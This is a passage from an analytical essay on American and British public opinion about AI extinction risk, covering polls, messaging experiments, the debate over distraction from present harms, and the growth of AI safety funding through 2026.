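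In the same poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Yet The Express Tribune reported that about half of the respondents to the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Many people apparently think the executives are honest about the danger but don't trust them to deal with it.

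All of these September polls came out within about three weeks of the resignation, so they can't show whether the extra concern lasted.

### Liberals became more worried and conservatives did not

In 2023, conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were worried rose from 42% that year to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

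The size of the partisan split depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", a 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, a 10-point gap.

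Democrats and Republicans may differ on AI because they take their cue from politicians and news channels they trust. Trump played down fears about AI in September, and critics of Fox News accused it that week of defending the AI industry. This may have widened the gap, but the gap already existed. In early 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end humanity. By that spring, 51% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans expected AI's effects on society to be negative.

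Some people interested in AI safety expected this. In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion of early polling on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter guessed that AI extinction would eventually become a liberal issue, though not inevitably. Another joked that the only reason the two sides did not differ was that nobody had yet told them which position their team supported.

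### Britain and other countries

Most of the detailed polling is American. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a rise in worry during the week of the September 2026 warnings. That worry was about AI's effects in general, so the rise is only weak evidence about fear of extinction.

American results may not carry over to other countries. *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, by the polling company Ipsos, found that 35% of Americans thought AI's current effect on society was negative and only 10% thought it was positive, while most of the rest called it mixed. Ipsos ranks the United States among the countries most pessimistic about AI. If concern about extinction depends on people's general opinion of AI, as the YouGov series suggests, it may well be lower in countries that are more enthusiastic about AI.

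### Most people want rules and a slower pace

Americans have favoured slowing AI down for as long as pollsters have asked about the pause letter. In early April 2023, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. YouGov then tested whether its description of the letter had produced this result. It gave different people one of three versions of the question:

- With no arguments at all, 57% supported a pause.
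- With the signatories' fears included, 61% did.
- With those fears and the critics' reply, 60% did.

Support was therefore high even among people who heard nothing about "profound risks", and the critics' arguments made almost no difference.

The later polls asked about different policies. In spring 2026, 75% of Americans told YouGov that governments should regulate AI more, including 48% who said much more. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted development to slow but not stop. Asked to choose in the Politico poll, 48% preferred pausing because AI was already "good enough" and 31% preferred carrying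 on for the sake of its benefits.

These majorities don't show that people want rules because they fear extinction. Among Americans, 48% wanted much more regulation but only 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race, so at least 30% wanted much more regulation without that level of concern. Deepfakes, privacy and jobs are more common worries and could easily explain their answers. People are also less sure about more specific policies. When asked whether the federal government should stop states from passing their own AI laws, 31% of Americans said yes, 40% said no and 30% were not sure.

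### Very few people put AI first

Ruth, who was "very concerned" about AI but ranked it far below rent and health insurance, is fairly typical. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but just 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

In a group of 100 such voters, 27 think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct, but only two of them put AI in their top two issues. Four of the other 73 voters also do. That is about 7% of those who think extinction is likely and about 5% of everyone else. Because the published figures are rounded, the first share could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. On these numbers, voters who think extinction is likely are barely more likely than others to prioritise AI. Four of the six voters who prioritise it don't think extinction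 is likely, so most appear to have some other reason.

Other polls from before the September warnings found that voters gave AI equally low priority. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) covers 1,500 likely voters in closely fought congressional districts. Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters for their two most important issues, and Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss.

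| Poll | What voters chose | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May 2026 | Top priority for Congress | 1% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Two most important issues | 6% |
| Puck, July 2026 | Most important issue | 2% |
| Puck, July 2026 | Two most important issues | 4% |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | One issue for candidates to discuss | Below 4% |

In Puck's poll, 45% of voters named the cost of living as one of their top two issues, and 30% named political corruption. In Pew's poll, 29% named an economic issue.

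Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported research by David Shor's company, Blue Rose Research, in which AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results above, because an issue can outrank all three and still matter to very few voters. In Puck's poll, 4% of respondents put AI in their top two issues, compared with 2% for gun rights, 2% for abortion and 6% for climate change and the environment. Blue Rose's respondents were also worried about AI's effect on the economy, which is a different problem from extinction.

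Priority polls may undercount people who are worried about AI and jobs, because they can choose "jobs and the economy" instead. These polls are less likely to miss people whose main worry is extinction by AI, since no other answer on Puck's list describes it.

*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, a Punchbowl News survey of senior congressional staff published in spring 2026, found that 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterm elections, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be.

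Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that people rank AI low because they haven't yet seen much effect on their own lives. Jain compares the issue to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. On this view, people could quickly rank AI higher after a crisis. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that poll answers about extinction by AI don't reflect real beliefs and would not affect how anyone votes. Another largely agreed but said the answers at least show that the public would be very concerned if the issue became more prominent.

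A partial test came in September 2026, when there was a real security breach and a week of alarming news two months before an election. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported on election day that about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten the state of democracy. That left roughly three in ten for all other issues combined. AI did not become one of the main issues of the election, though it could have gained several points since July and still been far behind. The breach had hurt companies rather than households, so it may not have been the kind of crisis Jain and Yank-Jacobs had in mind.

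Safety-focused organisations could gain support even if AI remains a low priority for voters. The Argument's poll suggests that about 2% of registered voters in the United States, or around three million people, both think extinction by AI is likely and rank AI among their top two issues. If one in fifteen of them gave $20 a month, safety-focused organisations would receive about $50 million a year, roughly what the whole field spent in 2020.

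## Whether hearing about extinction changes minds

Despite the warnings, public concern about AI ending humanity was much the same in spring 2026 as in April 2023. The warnings may have persuaded few people, or they may have persuaded many while something else reassured others. Polls can't distinguish between these explanations, but experiments can help.

### Why polls before and after a news wave are not enough

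Suppose Ruth told a pollster in April 2026 that she was "somewhat concerned" about extinction by AI, and in late September that she was "very concerned". Jacob Coxon's warning may have changed her mind, or it may have been the Hugging Face breach, a friend losing her job, or a new chatbot that did Ruth's tax return in a minute. All of these came between the two polls, and most pollsters don't even question the same people twice.

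In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who reads about extinction. With enough participants, the two groups will contain roughly equal numbers of anxious people, liberals and people with unemployed friends. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the reading must be the cause.

A cheaper method is to ask one group the same questions before and after they read an argument. Only about ten minutes pass, so outside news is unlikely to affect the answers. But people can often guess what the researcher hopes to find, and they will have AI in mind when they answer again because they have just read about it. Without a comparison group, researchers can't tell how much of the change comes from the argument.

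### Three experiments with headlines

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), ran the largest experiments on the subject and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 participants through a website that pays people to take part in research: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

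The experiment randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second saw headlines about AI's present harms, the third saw headlines about its benefits, and the control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI might do. The table gives the difference in ratings between the extinction-headline group and the control group.

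| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's ability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the results marked with an asterisk remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all of them had been false, three or four would still have looked true by chance.

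A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one point and the other 72 not moving. The five headlines therefore had a real but small effect. On a ten-point version of the same question in June, the rise was 0.31, which is smaller relative to the scale and was not statistically significant after the correction. Participants still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

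In the experiments, researchers had people read headlines and measured their opinions immediately afterwards. In ordinary life, people skip such headlines, forget them, or hear a rebuttal the next day.

### Articles, videos and a book event

The Existential Risk Observatory tested whole articles and videos in April 2023. It recruited 350 American adults, 50 for each of seven items, and asked them to rank three events that could cause human extinction within a century, both before and after reading or watching their item. AI became more prominent in the answers of 52% of those given an article from The Economist. The figure was 48% for a CNN interview with Stuart Russell and for Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in TIME, and about 30% for two items from Fox News. Depending on the item, the average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and concern rose by 0.7 to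 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

These tests had no control group. The observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade more, since over 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and TIME, compared with around 58% for Fox News. But with 50 people per item, each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points. The items also differed in content. The Fox News video covered the White House's response to concerns about AI, while in the CNN interview a leading scientist argued for a pause.

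Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes at a Harvard event about the book on 11 March 2026. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put objections to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin also wrote up the audience survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped assess the effect of his own talk.

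About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 29 people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

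The audience had chosen to attend and started out far more worried than AI researchers are. There was no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the numbers both before and after the talk. Even after an hour of argument from one of the best-known advocates of the extinction case, six in ten gave the same answer as before.

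Smaller tests also found modest or unclear effects. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes an early test in which persuasive essays raised concern among the blog's readers by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of an informal poll of the American public. The organisers found the results "very confusing".

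The observatory's items produced larger changes than Hoes and Gilardi's headlines. An article or a video gives people more to think about than a headline does, but the observatory's weaker design probably inflated its numbers too. The randomised result still shows that reading about extinction makes some people take it more seriously, at least for a few minutes. None of the three groups (Hoes and Gilardi, the observatory and the Harvard organisers) checked weeks later whether the change had lasted. If it fades quickly, that would help explain how three years of news could leave national concern about where it started.

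### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics worry instead that the warnings persuade people too well. In a 2023 editorial, Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial. In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that treating hypothetical harms as more important than existing ones diverts money and lawmakers' attention.

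The argument starts from the fact that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about what deserves it. Extinction is dramatic, so it takes up attention that biased software or fraud would otherwise have received. Money, expertise and legislation, which are also limited, then follow that attention. A foundation, for example, can't spend the same $10 million on preventing both extinction and discrimination.

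Attention is limited, but attention to extinction does not necessarily come at the expense of attention to other dangers of AI. Someone who spends an hour reading about extinction may have taken that hour from football rather than from an article on biased hiring software. Reading about one danger of AI can also lead people to read about others.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction headlines made people take present harms less seriously, and found no consistent sign that they did. In May 2024, people who had seen the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that only just failed the correction for multiple tests. The June experiment found a small change in the other direction. The simple average of the two is a drop of about 0.15 points, which is too small to worry about even if it is real. In a separate survey about 16 AI concerns,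 Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research and tools, found that one dominant factor lay behind the answers, meaning that people who worry about one thing AI might do tend to worry about the rest.

However, a participant can rate both extinction and fraud nine out of ten, while a senator with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the question still open for institutions, funding and regulation.

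For institutions, the best evidence is what happened in 2023, when the warnings first became prominent:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits the critics' account better, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.
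- **Grants.** In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on present harms, got $1.1 million over two years, after $1 million over three. On 1 November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for this kind of work.
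- **Followers.** Well-known critics of AI's present harms gained followers on Twitter faster during and after the spring's warnings than before them. Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump.
- **Searches.** Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the warnings, and so did searches for most of the critics and their organisations. Searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell.

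Searches could have risen only because interest in AI grew after ChatGPT, so a comparison has to account for that growth. One statistical model of Google searches since January 2022 assumes that general interest in AI affects interest in extinction and in each of the other topics, and that interest in extinction may also affect the other topics directly. It also assumes that any other causes of interest in extinction are unrelated to any other causes of interest in those topics.

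On those assumptions, most of the effects can't be distinguished from zero. When interest in extinction was one standard deviation higher, interest in copyright was 0.3 standard deviations lower and interest in "AI ethics" was 0.1 lower, while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League was 0.3 higher and interest in Bender was 0.4 higher. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. A difference of 0.3 is moderate, enough to move a topic from its median week to about its 62nd percentile.

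The model's author concedes that its assumptions are false. A Senate hearing at which one witness discussed extinction and another discussed bias would increase searches for both, and the model would wrongly attribute the interest in bias to the discussion of extinction. People also search for "copyright" for many reasons unconnected with AI. The grants are weak evidence too, because foundations take months to decide on grants and may have chosen these before the warnings.

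Critics blame talk of extinction for hype and investment that draw attention away from present harms, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and for much of the talk. According to the paper, warnings could still distract from present harms if they are abstract, concern only systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly play down those harms.

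The evidence from 2023 counts heavily against the strongest form of the distraction argument, because the groups expected to lose money and attention gained both. They might have gained more without the warnings, but no one has found a way to test that. The evidence also ends that autumn, too early to show any slow change in what foundations and legislators consider important.

### Do extinction messages move people to act?

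Some people who want to prevent extinction think talking about it is a poor way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should start with AI's effects on jobs and children instead. Two of the four co-authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI's risks.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. They admit that they took these psychological explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

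Their main evidence is a test of 18 messages with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

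This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show how many people any of them would move. Every message might persuade at least a fifth of readers to write to Congress, or none might persuade anyone. The study had no control group that saw no message, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone acted. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and a badly written message could have done the same to existential risk.

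Two details complicate the conclusion. Existential risk came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, the group most likely to be choosing a career. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did moderately well, although an AI-designed plague is a standard extinction scenario. A threat people can't picture may put them off more than mass death does.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about AI causing harm. All the stories raised concern, but those about identifiable individuals raised it more than those about statistics.

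A larger test came from Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest movements. Its funding proposal, *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, described planned experiments in Britain and the United States. According to the essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the British trial took place in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. The lab randomly assigned which of several AI harms they read about, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

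This trial is better evidence than the American test because it assigned participants at random. The top harm scored exactly 100, so the index is probably relative, and a score of 14 would then not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants went on to sign a real petition for AI regulation, but the essay doesn't break that figure down by what they had read.

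The essay adds two examples from outside the laboratory. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is a little unfair because attending a protest takes more effort than signing a petition.

Extinction can come last among several harms and still have some effect. In another randomised experiment, 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about catastrophic AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised the share who called the existential risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, and it increased support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were also slightly more likely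 than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks. The experiment used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles could explain part of these results.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether extinction messages lead people to donate or volunteer. The evidence on contacting a legislator is limited to what people say would move them to do it. Hoes and Gilardi asked about signing a petition in their earlier experiments, but their article reports results only for the ratings. This is the biggest gap in the research for safety-focused organisations, because a short-lived change of opinion doesn't fund their staff.

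### What September 2026 adds

Ten months before Coxon's resignation, Trippenbach and colleagues pointed out that searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low despite the famous statements of 2023. They added that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. But extinction can hold the public's attention. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

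Their actual claim was about action, and the record there is mixed. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition for binding federal law, had 29,455 signatures by late October. Two Resistbot open letters to American legislators from 10 September, *Enact AI Regulations Now!!* and *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, collected 1,604 and 645. These numbers are small relative to the audience, as the Care2 petition got fewer than one signature for every 3,000 views of Coxon's post. AI also did not become a leading issue in the midterm elections.

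Research from that summer suggests why this wave went further than earlier ones. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script moment by moment. The late July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as evidence that catastrophe was plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script described the Hugging Face breach instead. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and warnings of future catastrophes no longer struck them as scaremongering.

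Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives no numbers. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, for instance by admitting that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film, so the breach may not fully explain the result. But Trippenbach and colleagues' own theory predicts it. They argued that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, succeeded because viewers already knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Until July 2026, people warning about loss of control had no such example. The events of September therefore weaken the blanket conclusion that extinction is an ineffective theme, but support the reasoning behind it. Repeating the 18-message test with messages about the breach would help settle the matter.

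Engagious still recommends opening with jobs, data centres and children, then discussing the breach, and then catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws passed because of everyday harms will also help with the larger danger, since safety testing, independent audits and liability rules would apply to both. They also warn that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that people in AI safety have long worried that everyday concerns could push extinction out of the legislation altogether.

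Participants in Engagious's first round supported all six policies it tested, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. A campaign group that wants a particular law may therefore not need to convince voters that AI could kill everyone. An organisation that needs researchers probably has to convince recruits of this, because few people will retrain to study loss of control if their concern is that a data centre raised their electricity bill.

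## Money for safety organisations

The largest funders of AI safety work expect to give well over $1 billion in 2026, whereas the whole field spent about $50 million in 2020. Although AI extinction became a famous idea during those years, most of the increase comes from donors who were already funding this work before the pause letter, so the increase is not good evidence that publicity brings in money.

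### Giving from 2022 to 2026

Most of the figures below, in millions of dollars, are from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a website where people fund AI safety projects and keeps a running list of the field's funders. The totals for Coefficient Giving since 2024 are from its own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
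|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | – | 46* | 168 | 351 | over 1,000* |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | – | – | 0 | 250* |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | – | 30 or less* | 60 | 200* |
| Macroscopic | – | – | – | 30 | 100* |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 7 | 33 | 41 | 35 | 64 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 5–6* | 5–6* | 5–6* | 1 | 4* |
| FTX Future Fund | 20* | closed | closed | closed | closed |

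An asterisk marks an estimate, target or forecast, and a dash marks a year with no comparable figure. The last figure for the Long-Term Future Fund includes the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced it in August 2026. The FTX figure covers commitments up to mid-June 2022, some of which the fund never paid.

Several rows include funding for causes other than AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's totals do so from 2023 on, although about 86% of its 2025 money went to AI. Its 2022 figure, from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, is for AI alone. Macroscopic's "up to $100m" for 2026 also covers animal welfare and other interests.

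Adding up a column would count some money twice, because some funders give to or through others. The Long-Term Future Fund is spending most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round that also distributes money from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants.

Coefficient's figures depend on what it counts. Its $351 million for 2025 covers technical safety research, security and building up the field. Its public grant list shows $324.3 million that year for its AI fund, or $409 million together with a second fund for global catastrophic risks. The 2023 figure comes from published grants alone, so part of the apparent increase to $168 million in 2024 comes from the change in counting method.

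The public list is also incomplete. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) warned that the data might omit up to half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. The AI fund lists $240.6 million so far for 2026. It omits three large grants, to Resolution, Redwood Research and a new mathematics institute, which would bring the total to about $480 million. The only evidence for the rest of the expected $1 billion is Coefficient's own statements, including that it committed $352 million in August alone.

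### The same donors, giving more

In July 2026 the bulletin's compiler concluded that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had long been in the field. AI's growing prominence had not yet brought much money from people newly convinced of the danger.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving rose from $35 million in 2025 to $64 million in 2026. Nearly all of the increase came from Moskovitz, who was already the field's biggest donor, so it doesn't show that the cause attracted new supporters. Tallinn, the fund's original donor, paid for $34.1 million of the grants in its main 2026 round, about as much as the fund gave in the whole of 2025. Moskovitz paid for the other $29 million.

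Organisations that list several funders may still depend on one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments to FAR.AI, a research group founded in 2022, from five principal supporters. Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies Coefficient's grant records, shows $28.7 million from Coefficient, spread over three years.

The bulletin's conclusion is better supported for funds than for the donors behind them, because an old fund can pass on money from new donors. Longview mostly moves the money of wealthy philanthropists it advises, so its growth could come from clients who first heard about AI risk in 2023. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that Coefficient also directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than its main funders, Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, more than twice as much as in 2024.

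Little of that outside money seems to have reached AI safety at first. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over about two years, mostly to global health. That may be changing. In a May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's staff wrote that they were advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. The post does not explain how those funders became interested.

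### Possible new donors

The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a big stake in OpenAI. Manifund's estimate of $250 million would make it the second-largest funder of 2026. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by 1 November it had not published a list of recipients. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people and the safety of AI models, so some of the money will go to work on present harms. The foundation is a poor example of a donor won over by newspaper stories, because it can afford these grants thanks to OpenAI's value and one of OpenAI's co-founders runs the programme.

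More than a dozen donors from several countries pay into Astralis, a British foundation with a Swedish sister organisation, and none of them dominates. It distributed over $30 million in its first 18 months and planned to reach about $100 million in 2026. Some of the donors may well have taken an interest because of warnings about AI extinction, but Astralis doesn't publish a full list of its donors.

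Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million to a new AI safety fund on 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Despite the timing, the resignation may not have prompted the commitment, because Beckers and his sister had set up the foundation behind the fund in 2023 and it had already supported groups such as Apollo Research. JueYan Zhang, formerly of the investment firm BlackRock, also started a fund in 2023, which has raised more than $30 million. If publicity drew either man to AI safety, it was probably publicity from 2023, which was also ChatGPT's first full year.

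Manifund's estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, with some double counting. Three new donors, the OpenAI Foundation, Astralis and Beckers's fund, account for about a fifth of that. Without the OpenAI Foundation, the new donors' share is about 6%, or $110 million a year. The July conclusion therefore needs a small correction, because even $110 million is more than twice what the whole field spent in 2020. But new donors have contributed little of the growth since then.

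Long-established American foundations have contributed even less. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world. In an average hour of August 2026, Coefficient committed about as much as those two grants combined. The cryptocurrency billionaire Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that the money had materialised.

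Companies made some promises soon after the September warnings. Mercor, which supplies expert-made training data to AI developers, offered $5 million for safety research on 15 September. In October the chip maker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power it valued at $250 million over five years. A company can arrange a gift like Mercor's quickly, so publicity may have contributed. But both firms also sell to AI companies and have commercial reasons to look responsible. An earlier effort by the leading AI companies, the AI Safety Fund, stayed small. It began in October 2023 with just over $10 million, and one round of grants gave 11 projects a total of more than $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund now appears to be winding down.

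#### Governments

Government research funding is the strongest evidence that support for AI safety does not depend only on long-standing donors. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union began to pay for the work. Governments are not giving away fortunes made in AI, and ministers do respond to news coverage.

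However, much of this money pays for the states' own institutes, and a large part of the rest goes to universities. For example, AI Forge, a programme of two American government research agencies, offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million to university-led projects. Public funding can also include private donations. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation set aside for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024. If government spending did overtake philanthropy in 2023, Coefficient's growth since then may well have put philanthropy ahead again.

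#### Small donors

About three million American voters think extinction by AI is likely and prioritise the issue. Even if each of them gave $20 a month, the total would be $720 million a year, less than Coefficient alone expects to give to AI safety in 2026.

The Long-Term Future Fund got about half of its 2022 income from direct donations, a larger share than most funders in the field, but its grants fell from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025. The fund closed, and its managers partly blamed friction within their parent organisation over what they could support, so the decline doesn't prove that donors lost interest. About $5.9 million passed through Manifund's own website in 2025 and $7.05 million in the first ten months of 2026, but these totals include money from wealthy donors who let others choose the projects.

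### Was it publicity, wealth or progress in AI?

Coefficient's giving to unrelated causes has also risen, which suggests that its donors are richer or more willing to spend. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz were approaching a "spend-down rate", at which their giving would use up their fortune. Coefficient's total giving rose by over 50% in 2025 to more than $1 billion, and Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that it was on track for $2 billion in 2026.

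In 2024 Coefficient gave perhaps $670 million, of which $168 million went to AI safety and around $500 million to other causes. By 2026 its giving to other causes had roughly doubled to about $1 billion, while its AI safety funding had grown sixfold, also to about $1 billion. On a rough calculation, AI safety would have received around $340 million in 2026 if its funding had grown only as fast as that of other causes. The general growth in Coefficient's giving therefore doesn't explain the remaining $660 million or so.

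Coefficient's own explanation is progress in AI. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking cites systems that write software by themselves, the AI companies' revenue, personal experience of using AI, and experts' forecasts that transformative AI will arrive sooner than they previously expected. Coefficient also wants organisations to be large enough to use money from the new fortunes that AI may produce. It does not list publicity as a reason. Funders don't always know what influenced them, but the dates support Coefficient's account.

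Coefficient doubled its AI giving in 2025, when risk and safety featured less in AI news than in either of the previous two years. In May 2026, Coefficient's staff already expected to give about $1 billion that year, two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and four months before Coxon resigned. Funding for the wider field was slow to increase after the warnings of 2023. One reader of *Historical EA funding data* calculated that grants for long-term risks of all kinds were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022, although those figures left out several funders.

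A delayed effect is still possible, since organisations need time to hire people and draw up plans. But Coefficient has funded AI safety since 2015, so it knew about extinction scenarios before the coverage in 2023. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical argument even if they would never win a majority vote, which gives Coefficient no reason to wait for public opinion.

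The Survival and Flourishing Fund is harder to interpret because its giving rose sharply in 2023, from about $7 million for AI alone to $33 million for all causes. However, its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he was one of the people trying to alarm others about AI.

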